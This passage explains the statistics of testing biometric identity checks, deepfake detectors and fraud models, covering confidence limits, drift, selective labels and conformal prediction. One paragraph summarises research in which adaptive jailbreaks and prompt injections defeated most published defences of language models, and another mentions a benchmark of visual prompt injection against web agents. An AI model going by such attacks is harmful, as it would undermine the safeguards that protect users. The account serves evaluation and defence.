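DHS included all three in its test of selfies against identity documents. The test had 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of the 16 systems met all the minimum standards and five met the goals. Three systems failed to match more than half of the genuine pairs, perhaps because of how their vendors had configured them. Some systems failed at an earlier step, cropping the face out of the document.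 Paravision, one of the five that met the goals, reports a false non-match rate below 0.08 percent.

DHS also tested impostors with similar demographics to the document's owner, because a thief with several stolen licences could choose the one whose owner is most like him. False matches became 11 times as common on the median system, which would raise a rate of 1 in 10,000 against random impostors to about 1 in 900. Only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable rates against these impostors. Shufti, another of the five, reports 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 1 in 5,000. That is good by the standards of the test, but twice the rate that NIST allows.

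### Fakes held up to the camera

In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a video on another phone. The international standard for testing defences against these attacks is ISO/IEC 30107-3. It has several measures, and vendors often quote only the most flattering one.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| APCER | Fakes of one kind that the liveness check takes for live people |
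| BPCER | Live people that the liveness check takes for fakes |
| IAPAR | Fakes of one kind that get through the whole system, including the face match |
| RIAPAR | A combination of the fakes accepted and the genuine users rejected |

Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR* explains that the standard's 2023 revision introduced RIAPAR. The metric is useful because a system that rejects everybody has a perfect IAPAR, the measure to which NIST applies its 7 percent limit.

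FIDO's test measures how often an identity check accepts fakes. The laboratory enrols 15 people and makes fakes of each by 14 methods. Six of the methods, such as printing a photograph from social media, take a layman less than a day. The other eight take up to a week and include paper masks and videos of the person blinking. The tester presents every fake ten times, which gives 150 attempts for each method and 2,100 in all. The system passes if it accepts at most 10 of the 150 attempts for each method and at most 84 overall.

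The test excludes a third class of attacks, which includes silicone masks, because they take experts more than a week to prepare. FIDO puts sophisticated voice synthesisers in the same class, but that rating looks out of date because fraudsters now routinely use cloned voices.

DHS tested two types of liveness check. An active check asks the user to do something, such as turn her head, and a passive one only analyses the picture. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives these results:

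| Type | Systems | Met the minimum standard for genuine users | Met the minimum standard for fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Passive | 12 | 8 | 1 |

Most of the passive systems were easy for both customers and attackers to get through. The exception was Paravision's, which accepted 1.7 percent of fakes, rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. Idemia's active system accepted 3.3 percent of fakes, rejected 4.8 percent of genuine users and took 23 seconds. Another active system accepted no fakes but rejected about 6 percent of genuine users, just over the 5 percent that DHS allowed.

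An honest applicant has to pass every stage. Suppose the document check rejects 10 percent of genuine applicants, the face match 1 percent and the liveness check 5 percent, so that each only just meets its limit. If the errors are independent, the share who get through is

0.90 × 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.85

and about 15 percent of honest applicants fail somewhere.

### Fakes fed in behind the camera

In an injection attack, the video comes from a program that imitates the phone's camera, so there is no screen edge or paper texture to detect. A service can look for signs of a virtual camera or of software that imitates a phone. It can also issue a challenge to which a response is hard to fake quickly, such as flashing coloured lights at the face in random order.

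NIST requires the first type of control. It also requires services to test their image analysis on available forgeries and give the error rates to client organisations on request, but it sets no maximum rate. FIDO requires less. The vendor describes its protections, and the laboratory checks that the description meets the requirement.

*Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), also known as CEN/TS 18099, sets out a test method from CEN, the European standards committee. CEN approved it provisionally for three years, and a 2026 edition has followed. Laboratories inject fake biometric data and also check that genuine users get through. The method does not cover presentation attacks, so a product also needs testing under ISO/IEC 30107-3, which does. CEN's method does not assess cryptographic hardware such as a phone's secure chip, and neither test examines the cryptography that might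 show which camera took the picture. An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is in preparation, and its first working draft was ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025).

iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* reports that the company's liveness check blocked every injection during 40 days of independent testing and wrongly rejected 1.3 percent of genuine users. The result is good evidence of the testers' effort, but it is hard to turn into a rate of missed attacks, because injection is more like breaking into a computer than drawing lots. An attacker might fail for 40 days and then find a method that works every time.

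### What a clean test supports

Where attempts do resemble independent draws, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a system makes each error with probability *p*. The chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

At 95 percent confidence, we rule out any *p* for which a clean test would have had less than a 5 percent chance. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the largest *p* that survives is roughly

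*p* = 3/*n*

If an identity check rejects all 300 fakes of one kind, testers can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it would accept at most about 1 percent of such fakes. This follows from the rule of three, which estimates that upper limit by dividing three by the number of trials when no fake is accepted. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials with no fake accepted.

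FIDO works at 80 percent confidence, which replaces the 3 in the rule of three with 1.61. Its higher level for remote identity checks uses 100 people, whose selfies and documents make 4,950 pairs. With no errors, FIDO's formula gives a false acceptance rate of at most 0.0325 percent, just under the required 1 in 3,000. At 95 percent confidence, the same result supports a rate of at most about 1 in 1,650. At the lower level, the laboratory tests 25 people and looks for a rate below 1 percent. The vendor has to support the claim of 1 in 10,000 with its own data.

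The liveness test also has a wide margin of error. A system that accepts 10 fakes out of 150 passes with an observed rate of 6.7 percent, but its true rate could be about 11 percent even if the attempts were independent. The attempts are not fully independent, because ten presentations of the same mask are likely to succeed or fail together.

A laboratory also cannot get a better figure by pooling the kinds of fake. If all 2,100 attempts failed, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.14 percent, but only for that mixture of fakes. An attacker who finds that paper masks work will keep using them rather than mix the kinds as the laboratory did. For each kind, the evidence is still 150 failed attempts, which can only put the success rate below about 2 percent.

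### Why 250 people do not make 31,125 trials

Finding 30,000 separate impostors would be expensive, so laboratories compare everyone with everyone else. A group of 250 people gives

250 × 249 / 2 = 31,125

pairs. If none matched, the rule of three would appear to support a false match rate just under 1 in 10,000. FIDO's table makes this calculation with 245 people and 29,890 pairs.

But each person appears in 249 of the pairs. Suppose, as an invented example, that one person in 1,000 has a face that the algorithm finds hard to distinguish from others. Any comparison involving such a person falsely matches 10 percent of the time, and no other comparison ever does. The overall false match rate is then about 1 in 5,000, twice the limit. A group of 250 contains nobody of this kind with probability

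0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

So 78 percent of laboratories would find no errors in 31,125 comparisons and pass the system. If the trials were independent, the probability of finding no errors would be only 0.2 percent. In the other 22 percent of laboratories, one difficult face would typically cause about 25 errors.

*Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) gives a way to estimate how many independent trials the 31,125 comparisons are worth, based on how strongly the errors cluster around particular people. The estimate is never less than half the number of people. This minimum makes sense because 250 people can form 125 pairs with nobody in common, and those comparisons are independent. A test with no errors provides nothing from which to estimate the clustering, so the formula uses the minimum of 125. The rule of three then supports a false match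 rate of at most 2.4 percent.

The upper figure of 2.4 percent is 240 times the lower figure of 0.01 percent, which depends entirely on an assumption about clustering. The upper figure is probably too high for a good modern algorithm. To support the lower figure, 1 in 10,000, without any such assumption, a laboratory would need 30,000 separate pairs, or 60,000 people.

When errors do occur, FIDO's laboratories use bootstrapping, which means repeatedly redrawing the volunteers and their comparisons at random from the original data to see how much the error rate varies. Fogliato and colleagues found that two popular versions of this method, one of which resembles FIDO's procedure, give intervals for the false match rate that are too narrow. In one of their simulations, two algorithms had the same accuracy, but three of the six methods they compared could lead a reader to conclude that one was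 worse. They recommend a formula that allows for the clustering of comparisons by person and still works when errors are rare. For the same reason, small differences between vendors in a published ranking deserve some suspicion.

### Differences between demographic groups

An average can hide a group for which the check works badly. In 2019 NIST measured the accuracy of face recognition by sex, age, and race or country of birth, and it continues to publish such comparisons. Verihubs, a company with a blog on identity checks, quotes a later NIST study that applied the same threshold to different groups. Among Polish men between 35 and 50, one comparison in 25,000 produced a false match, while among Nigerian women of 65 and over about one in 35 did, a rate some 700 times as high. This gap is extreme rather than typical, but it shows how little an overall rate may mean for an individual customer.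 Verihubs attributes the gap to training data in which white faces predominate.

NIST's 2025 guidelines forbid error rates for any group that are more than 25 percent worse than the overall rate. If the overall false match rate is 1 in 10,000, no group's may exceed 1.25 in 10,000. The service has to use the same threshold, *t*, for everyone, so protecting the group with the highest false match rate from impostors may mean raising *t* and turning away more genuine customers in every group.

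The 25 percent rule is very hard to confirm because it takes so many comparisons. If a group's true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, a laboratory would need about 430,000 independent comparisons within that group to distinguish about 43 false matches from 54. Even then, the group would pass at 95 percent confidence only about half the time. For false non-matches at NIST's limit of 1 percent, by the same calculation, the laboratory would need about 4,300 people in each group, each making one attempt.

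FIDO's demographic test is optional and much smaller. It uses 245 people, divides them by age, gender and skin tone into groups of 50 or more, and requires a false rejection rate below 6 percent in each. It doesn't cover false acceptance. The test could expose a system that fails badly for one group, but not a difference of 25 percent between groups.

Claims of perfect results in every group need similar care. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* relays the company's announcement that its product caught every fake in each gender, race and skin-tone group of an earlier DHS test. If a product catches all 300 fakes in a test, and the fakes are divided equally into six groups, each group has only 50 fakes. That result supports an upper limit of 6 percent on the share of fakes the product would miss in each group.

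### When testing alone cannot be enough

Aircraft software poses a harder version of this problem. Its engineers aim for fewer than one of the most serious failures per billion flight hours. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that ordinary testing could not establish such a rate. By the rule of three, it would take three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand machines.

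Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Part of their argument uses Bayesian statistics, which updates an earlier degree of belief with new evidence. If testers begin with no idea of the failure rate and see *n* trials without a failure, the probability that the next *n* will also have no failures is only about one half. A long run without failures therefore justifies confidence about a future run of similar length, but not about one a thousand times longer.

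A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 is a modest target by comparison, and a large enough test could support it. But a large bank may want a lower rate. If it faced a million impostors a year and wanted fewer than one to succeed on average, it would need three million independent trials with no false matches.

One reply is that testers rarely start without evidence. Suppose a proof and a good development record make engineers 90 percent sure that a payment program has no fault, and they think any fault would show up once in 1,000 payments. After 3,000 clean tests, their confidence should rise to 99.5 percent. But if the fault would appear only once in a million payments, the same tests leave their confidence at about 90 percent. Nearly all the confidence about very rare failures therefore comes from the earlier evidence. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence counts, but doubted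 that anyone could make it strong enough for the most extreme targets.

This reply helps more with ordinary code than with a face match. Engineers may reasonably believe that a short program has no faults, but they know that a face match has at least one, because it can confuse identical twins.

Another reply is to combine checks of different designs. If two checks each miss 1 percent of attacks and fail independently, both will miss the same attack only once in 10,000. The bank could then test each check with 300 clean trials instead of testing the pair with 30,000. Butler and Finelli objected that the saving depends on independence, and that confirming independence at such low rates would take as much testing as the combination was meant to avoid. They had evidence that different designs often don't fail independently. In an experiment in the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students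 at two universities write 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Multiplying the error rates of the parts of an identity check can badly understate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a face match has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and a liveness check accepts 1.7 percent of fakes. An attacker with a good video of the customer has close to a 1.7 percent chance of success, or 1 in 59, because the video shows the customer's face and so passes the face match almost every time. Multiplying the two rates would give a chance of about 1 in 590,000.

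A better second check would fail for different reasons from the first. NIST allows a service to post a code to an address it has already confirmed, and a stranger with a stolen licence and a deepfake would not normally receive it. However, the customer's brother might receive the code, and he may also look like the photograph on the licence.

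## Why test results stop holding

Suppose a bank finds in March that its face check accepts 2 percent of fakes. To rely on that figure in September, it has to assume that the fakes, the customers and the software are still much the same. The sample-size arithmetic for identity checks depends on the same assumption, because it treats every trial as a draw from one unchanging pool. In practice, fraudsters study the check, customers change their habits, vendors replace the model, and the bank never learns many of the outcomes.

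### Attackers who move second

A laboratory usually reports an average. If *e*(*a*) is the share of attempts that succeed with attack method *a*, and *P*(*a*) is that method's share of the test, then

average error = Σ *P*(*a*) *e*(*a*)

An attacker who can study the finished defence will keep to the best method, as with the paper masks, so the bank's risk is closer to

worst-case error = max *e*(*a*)

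taken over every method the attacker can afford. If a test uses 20 methods equally often, and 19 never work while one works 60 percent of the time, the average error is 3 percent and the worst case is at least 60 percent. It may be higher because someone may invent a better method after the test. Trying more attacks can only raise the estimate of the worst case. A robustness proof does give an upper limit, but only for tiny changes to an input.

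Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured this gap for 12 published defences of language models. Some target jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce harmful content. Others target prompt injections, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. Against two defences that rely on carefully arranged instructions, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time.

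These attackers had plenty of computing power, which a petty fraudster may lack. Nasr and colleagues reply that a defence that fails after a day's work on rented hardware is not secure in the way a cipher is. A test can also limit the number of attempts attackers get. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites an earlier study whose adaptive attacks got past all eight defences it tried, and limits its own attackers to ten rounds of feedback. A bank could set the limit to match the number of suspicious attempts it would tolerate before locking an account.

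Models that score loans and payments have the same weakness, but test results depend heavily on what the attacker can change. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network that predicts loan defaults. In the weaker test, they altered loan records freely and then discarded the impossible ones, such as those whose monthly payment did not match the amount, interest rate and term. On average, only 3.7 valid records per run changed the model's decision. When the attack kept records valid throughout and changed only fields that a borrower could influence, the average was 2,832.3.

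On a set of online payments, an attack that could alter any field while keeping records valid produced 93.7 successful records. An attack limited to the fields an attacker could plausibly control produced 4.3. A bank can therefore make evasion harder by basing its scores on data that customers cannot edit, such as the age of an account.

### Deepfake detectors and newer fakes

A deepfake detector can become outdated even if no attacker has studied it, because new generators leave different traces from old ones. Researchers often grade detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

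*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. The AUC of open-source detectors was 50 percent lower on the video than on earlier benchmarks, 48 percent lower on the audio and 45 percent lower on the images, which put many of them close to chance. The collection is probably harder than average, since people often submitted items they could not judge themselves. Commercial detectors did better, as did open-source ones after further training on part of the collection.

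Poor tuning also explains some of the gap. In the first tests, three retrained open-source image detectors were 61 to 69 percent accurate, against 82 percent for the best commercial product. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports 81 percent for one of the same simple approaches with better training settings.

In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) tested detectors on more than 500,000 fake images they had made with modern methods. Fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 0.6. Ordinary image compression could make the results considerably worse, which matters for identity checks because a phone may compress a selfie before sending it.

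The effect of age is clearest in an experiment at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of detector on two collections of webcam videos, made about six months apart with different generating tools.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC | Fakes caught | Genuine videos accepted |
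|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older videos | Older videos | 0.997 | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| Older videos | Newer videos | 0.902 | 64.2% | 95.8% |
| Newer videos | Newer videos | 0.998 | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| Newer videos | Older videos | 0.945 | 97.8% | 75.8% |

The older detector still ranked most new fakes above most genuine videos, but more than a third of the fakes now fell below its threshold. A bank that tracked only the AUC would underestimate the damage. Age explains only part of the loss. The newer detector also did worse on the older videos, where it rejected almost a quarter of the genuine ones, so the two collections must differ in other ways too.

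In *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested voice detectors on 12,000 clips from three recent speech generators and found that a detector that worked on one generator could fail on another. They report near-perfect results on all three for a product from UncovAI, but they work for that company.

One likely cause is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an accidental feature of its training data. If all the fakes in a collection went through the same video software, a detector may learn to recognise the software. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites recent work that attributes much of the apparent progress on benchmarks to such shortcuts.

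One remedy is to keep retraining the detector. BitMind, a company that sells one, refreshes its training data through a continuous contest between people who make fakes and people who detect them. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) tested successive versions of BitMind's detector on fakes from generators absent from the oldest version's training data. The AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. But on the videos that Chandra and colleagues collected, the detector caught only 24 percent of fakes when its threshold allowed 1 percent false alarms.

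Retraining on recent fakes alone can also make a detector worse. In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025), a model trained on a varied collection from 2019 matched or beat one trained on a 2025 collection on many test sets, including several recent ones. *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) tested 618 combinations of methods and settings for updating a detector as new image generators appeared, and estimated that even the best would do no better than chance after three time steps. The number of steps depends on the experiment's timetable of generators, so a bank can't convert it into months.

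### Drift in payments and customers

Drift is change over time in the data a model receives. It can occur even when attackers' skill stays the same, for example when a bank launches instant payments or customers start buying furniture through social media.

The mix of fraud also changes. IBTimes UK's *What Is a Deepfake?* cites figures from the trade body UK Finance on authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks the customer into sending the money. British losses to it rose 19 percent in 2025 to 576 million pounds, while losses to all payment fraud rose only 4 percent, to 1.28 billion. Authorised fraud therefore grew from about 39 to 45 percent of the total. If a model stopped 40 percent of authorised fraud by value and 90 percent of the rest in both 2024 and 2025, its overall rate would have fallen from about 70 to 67 percent.

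Banks look for drift by comparing recent data with data from the test period. A common measure is the population stability index, or PSI. The bank sorts payments into bands, for example by risk score, and computes

PSI = Σ (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*) ln(*qᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the share of payments in band *i* at the time of the test and *qᵢ* is the share now. Say the low, medium and high bands held 80, 15 and 5 percent of payments during the test, and now hold 60, 25 and 15 percent. The three terms are about 0.06, 0.05 and 0.11, so the PSI is 0.22. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.2 as drift. Statistical process control, which factories use to spot a faulty machine, is another approach. It follows a measurement over time and raises an alarm when the measurement leaves its normal range. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, adapted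 it at American Express for models whose results arrive late.

These methods compare data without using records of which payments were fraudulent, so they miss a change in how likely a given kind of payment is to be fraudulent. If fraud rises from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100 among payments of about 900 pounds to a new payee, but customers make as many such payments as before, each band's share of payments stays the same and the PSI is zero.

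Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, demonstrated this blind spot on 1.37 million loans. He changed the outcomes of some loans but left the borrowers' data alone, and the readings on his four monitors did not change. This was inevitable because no monitor used the outcomes, but it means that steady readings from such monitors are weak evidence that a fraud model still works.

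False alarms are also common. In Solozobov's data, ordinary change over 11 years pushed the combined alarm to its maximum in later periods. He also cites a study of supply-chain models in which every statistical test found a significant change, but none of the changes mattered in practice. With millions of payments, a test can detect differences far too small to affect a decision. To find out whether drift has done harm, the bank needs to know which payments were fraudulent.

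### Blocked payments have no outcome

A bank that blocks a payment never learns whether the payment was fraudulent. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases get a label such as "fraud" or "genuine". Medical researchers described a similar problem in the 1980s, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill, they misjudge the accuracy of the first examination.

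The online payment company Stripe had this difficulty with its fraud model. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* explains the company's solution with invented figures. A model scores a million payments, flags 100,000 for blocking and releases the other 900,000, of which 10,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Stripe also lets through a random 5 percent of the flagged payments. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent.

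The detection rate is the share of all fraud that the model flags. Each of the 5,000 randomly released payments stands for 20 flagged ones, so the 4,000 frauds among them represent about 80,000. The estimated detection rate is therefore 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89 percent. Other ways of counting give very different answers:

| Method | Fraud flagged | Total fraud | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
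| Use only payments the model chose to release | 0 | 10,000 | 0% |
| Treat every flagged payment as fraud | 100,000 | 110,000 | 91% |
| Add the random sample without weighting it | 4,000 | 14,000 | 29% |
| Count each sampled payment 20 times | 80,000 | 90,000 | 89% |

The second method comes close here, but it would have given the same 91 percent if every flagged payment had been genuine. It also doesn't show that the flagged payments include those of about 20,000 honest customers.

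Comparisons between a new model and the old one are especially likely to mislead. Suppose the new model would flag 76,000 of the 80,000 frauds that the old one flags, plus 5,000 of the 10,000 that the old one misses. Its true detection rate is 90 percent, slightly better than the old model's. But if the bank tests it only on payments that the old model released, it appears to catch 5,000 of 10,000 frauds, or 50 percent. In Manapat's account, a model retrained a year later on data that the first model had filtered looked much worse in tests. He attributes most of the drop to the missing payments, though engineers often blame such drops on fraudsters adapting.

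Stripe knowingly lets 4,000 frauds through in the random sample, which would cost 200,000 pounds at an average of 50 pounds each. A much smaller sample may be enough to estimate the detection rate. If the company released only 100 flagged payments and 80 were fraudulent, the 95 percent confidence interval would still run from about 88 to 90 percent, and the cost would fall to about 4,000 pounds. But 100 payments are too few to train a new model or to show which honest customers the old model keeps blocking.

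Stripe can also vary the chance of release, letting through more payments with scores just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and hardly any with the highest scores. A payment released with probability *r* then counts 1/*r* times, so one with a 20 percent chance counts five times. This reduces the cost, but a single fraud released with a chance of 1 in 1,000 counts as a thousand frauds and can swing the estimate.

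For a bank, the risk to customers is a more serious objection than the expense. A flagged transfer may contain a customer's savings, and the bank would be letting a suspected thief take them to get a measurement. It could sample only small payments and promise to refund any loss, but it would then learn nothing about large ones.

Theory gives a reason to bear some of this cost. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) shows in a simplified model that a decision-maker who cares about the long-run average result should always keep some chance of accepting a case, because otherwise an early mistake can become permanent. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every loan applicant would repay, but the lender accepts only a tenth of them. Retraining on the accepted loans pushes the model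 to its most extreme setting, where it rates the rejected applicants as the least likely to repay. This happens without any applicant changing their behaviour, and the lender sees only repaid loans, which appear to confirm its choices.

Past enforcement decisions are a poor record of who broke the rules. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on simulated company data, includes 659 delivery couriers whom an automated system had warned. The system later removed 203 of them, including 199 thieves. But 254 of the 456 couriers it did not remove were also thieves, so removal identified only 44 percent of the thieves in the group. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed a suggestion in its instructions and treated past removals and confirmed thefts as the truth. The model it built achieved an AUC of 0.932 against those records, but this score measures how well the model reproduced past decisions, not how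 well it found thieves.

### Late reports and invented customers

Even a released payment may take weeks to label, because a customer first has to notice the fraud and report it. Stripe waits 60 days before it uses payments for training or testing. Solozobov puts the usual delay in fraud detection at 30 to 180 days. The most recent reliable error rate is therefore based on fraud from some months ago.

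In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proves that no certificate can guarantee a limit on today's error rate without an assumption about how risk changes. The proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, every payment the bank approved today whose outcome is still unknown is fraudulent, and in the second, none are. The bank's records are identical in both, so it would issue the same certificate, which would be false in the first world.

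Deng therefore adds an allowance for the age of the evidence:

current risk ≤ limit from past audits + *L* × average age of the audits

An audit here is a full check of a randomly chosen case, and *L* is the fastest rate at which the bank thinks risk could grow. Suppose audits put an upper limit of 0.3 percent on fraud among approved payments, their average age is three months, and *L* is 0.1 percentage points a month. Three months of growth at that rate adds 0.3 points, so the certified limit is 0.6 percent. If risk could really grow at 0.2 points a month, the correct limit would be 0.9 percent. The bank must choose *L* before it sees the audit results, and it cannot work out *L* from changes in the model's scores.

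Fresher evidence requires a smaller allowance, but each audit of an automated decision takes an analyst's time. In simulations on three public data sets, Deng found that a bank could automate 67 to 84 percent of decisions while reviewing 24 to 46 percent of cases. Deng set *L* to zero for these figures, so they are a best case. Too few audits delayed automation, and too many used up the time it was supposed to save.

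Some fraud goes unreported. A synthetic identity combines real and invented details, such as a genuine identity number and a false name, to create a customer who does not exist. When a fraudster borrows money in that name, there may be no victim to complain, and the lender may record the loss as an ordinary bad debt. Help Net Security's *Synthetic identities leave US lenders with $2.4 billion in fraud exposure* (2026) reports an estimate by the credit agency TransUnion that, as of the end of June, US lenders could lose $2.4 billion to such identities, including $1.5 billion in car loans.

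Random release does not solve this problem, because an invented customer will not report a released payment either. In the Stripe example, 5,000 unreported frauds among the released payments would lower the true detection rate from 89 to 84 percent, but the data would not show the drop. To find such frauds, the lender would have to investigate a random sample of accounts that look normal.

*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that a bank that refuses to open an account can never confirm that the applicant was a fraudster. If the bank labels every refused application as fraud when it trains its next model, the honest people it refused become false examples of fraud.

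### When the model itself changes

Each test so far covers one version of a model. Miyachi and Uys tested the version of BitMind's detector dated 15 April 2026, which the company's service offered when they published. Since BitMind's method is to keep replacing the detector, a bank that connects later may get a different one. The bank would need the vendor to identify each version and announce changes in advance.

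Banks can check an update with a regression test, which reruns a stored set of cases and looks for results that have become worse. The bank has to compare the results case by case, because the total number of errors can stay the same even when new errors appear. Suppose the old and new versions of a liveness check each accept 200 of 10,000 stored fakes, but only 50 fakes are accepted by both. The error rate is still 2 percent, but the new version accepts 150 fakes that the old one rejected, and rejects 150 that the old one accepted. The bank also has to set the threshold again to suit the new model's scores.

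If the software always gives the same output for the same input, a regression test shows exactly how the new version handles the stored cases. This helps the bank check that a fraud it has already suffered cannot succeed again in the same form. The test gives little information about other cases, and the stored fakes also become outdated. The older detector in the Turing Institute's experiment would have passed a regression test made of older videos while missing more than a third of the newer fakes.

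Running the old and new versions of a model on live payments gives more current evidence. Solozobov describes the payment company Adyen running "ghost" models, which score real payments without affecting them. The comparison shows where the two versions disagree, but outcomes are needed to show which one is right. A bank with a random sample of released payments can score them with the new version to estimate that version's detection rate before switching.

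### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns any model's scores into decisions with a guaranteed error rate. It does not depend on how the model works, so a bank can repeat it after each update. It needs a calibration set, which is a set of recent cases with known outcomes that the bank did not use for training.

Suppose the bank has 99 confirmed frauds and wants to flag at least 90 percent of future ones. It scores the 99 payments with the new model, sorts them from highest to lowest, and sets the threshold at the 90th score. If the next fraud is equally likely to take any place in the order of all 100, it has a 90 percent chance of being among the top 90, where the model flags it. The calculation is exact even with so few cases, and it holds for a poor model as well as a good one, although a poor model needs a lower threshold and so blocks more honest customers.

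The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the old and new cases were equally likely to come in any order. Drift breaks this assumption. So does a fraudster who looks for payments that score just below the threshold, because the next fraud will then probably score lower than most earlier ones. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that such violations are "all too common".

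A test result can stop holding simply because the mix of cases changes. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that conformal prediction falls short of its target when a harder group becomes more common. Suppose the threshold catches 95 percent of stolen-card frauds and 70 percent of authorised ones. If four in five frauds involve stolen cards, the overall rate is 90 percent, but if the two kinds become equally common, it drops to 82.5 percent. Many versions of the method calibrate on fraudulent and genuine cases together. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a change in the share of each outcome can then break the guarantee too, and recommends recalibrating with new, representative cases.

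A drift alarm can go off whether or not recalibration is urgent. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 pandemic, found that two standard drift detectors reported a shift for every task, whether the conformal guarantee had collapsed or survived.

Other methods adjust the threshold continuously, lowering it after a missed case and raising it slightly after a success. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) credits Gibbs and Candès with a version that works under any kind of change, but only on average over the whole stream of cases. If each month had the same number of frauds, a bank could catch 95 percent of them for eleven months, catch 35 percent during a major attack in the twelfth, and still average 90 percent. The method can adjust only after an outcome is known, so late reports slow its response.

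Recalibration brings back the problem of missing outcomes. If the 99 confirmed frauds all come from customers' complaints, the guarantee covers only fraud that customers notice and report. This excludes loans taken out under an invented identity, because there is no real customer to complain.

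## Human review of automated alerts

When a fraud model flags a payment, a bank often leaves the decision to an analyst. Model checking could show whether the analyst reviewed every case, but not how often she misjudged one. Her error rate matters as much as the model's, and it depends heavily on how many alerts she gets and how few are real.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a day, of which 1,000 (1 in 10,000) are fraudulent. Its model flags 90 percent of the fraudulent payments and 0.5 percent of the genuine ones. That gives 900 true alerts and about 50,000 false ones, so fewer than 2 percent of alerts are fraud. At three minutes per alert, review takes about 2,500 hours a day, a full day's work for more than 300 people.

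The base rate, *b*, is the share of all payments that are truly fraudulent. If the model flags a share *d* of the frauds and a share *f* of the genuine payments, then

share of alerts that are fraud = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is this small, *f* matters far more than *d*. Catching every fraud while keeping *f* the same would raise the share only from 1.8 to 2.0 percent. Cutting *f* to a tenth of its value while keeping *d* the same would raise it to 15 percent.

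Overlooking *b* is called the base-rate fallacy. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with showing that it also limits attack detection, because even a very accurate detector produces too many false alarms when attacks are rare.

A bank can improve the mix of cases its analysts review by letting software decide the clear ones. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an online retailer whose software automatically approved 82 percent of orders and declined 3 percent. Analysts saw mainly the uncertain orders, and about 15 percent of the orders in the researchers' trial were fraudulent.

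### Where the reviewer stands

Suppose the bank's model misses 10 percent of fraud and a reviewer misses 20 percent of the fraud she sees. If both check every payment independently and either can stop it, a fraud gets through only when both miss it:

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

If she sees only flagged payments and may release them, a fraud gets through when the model misses it or when she releases it:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28

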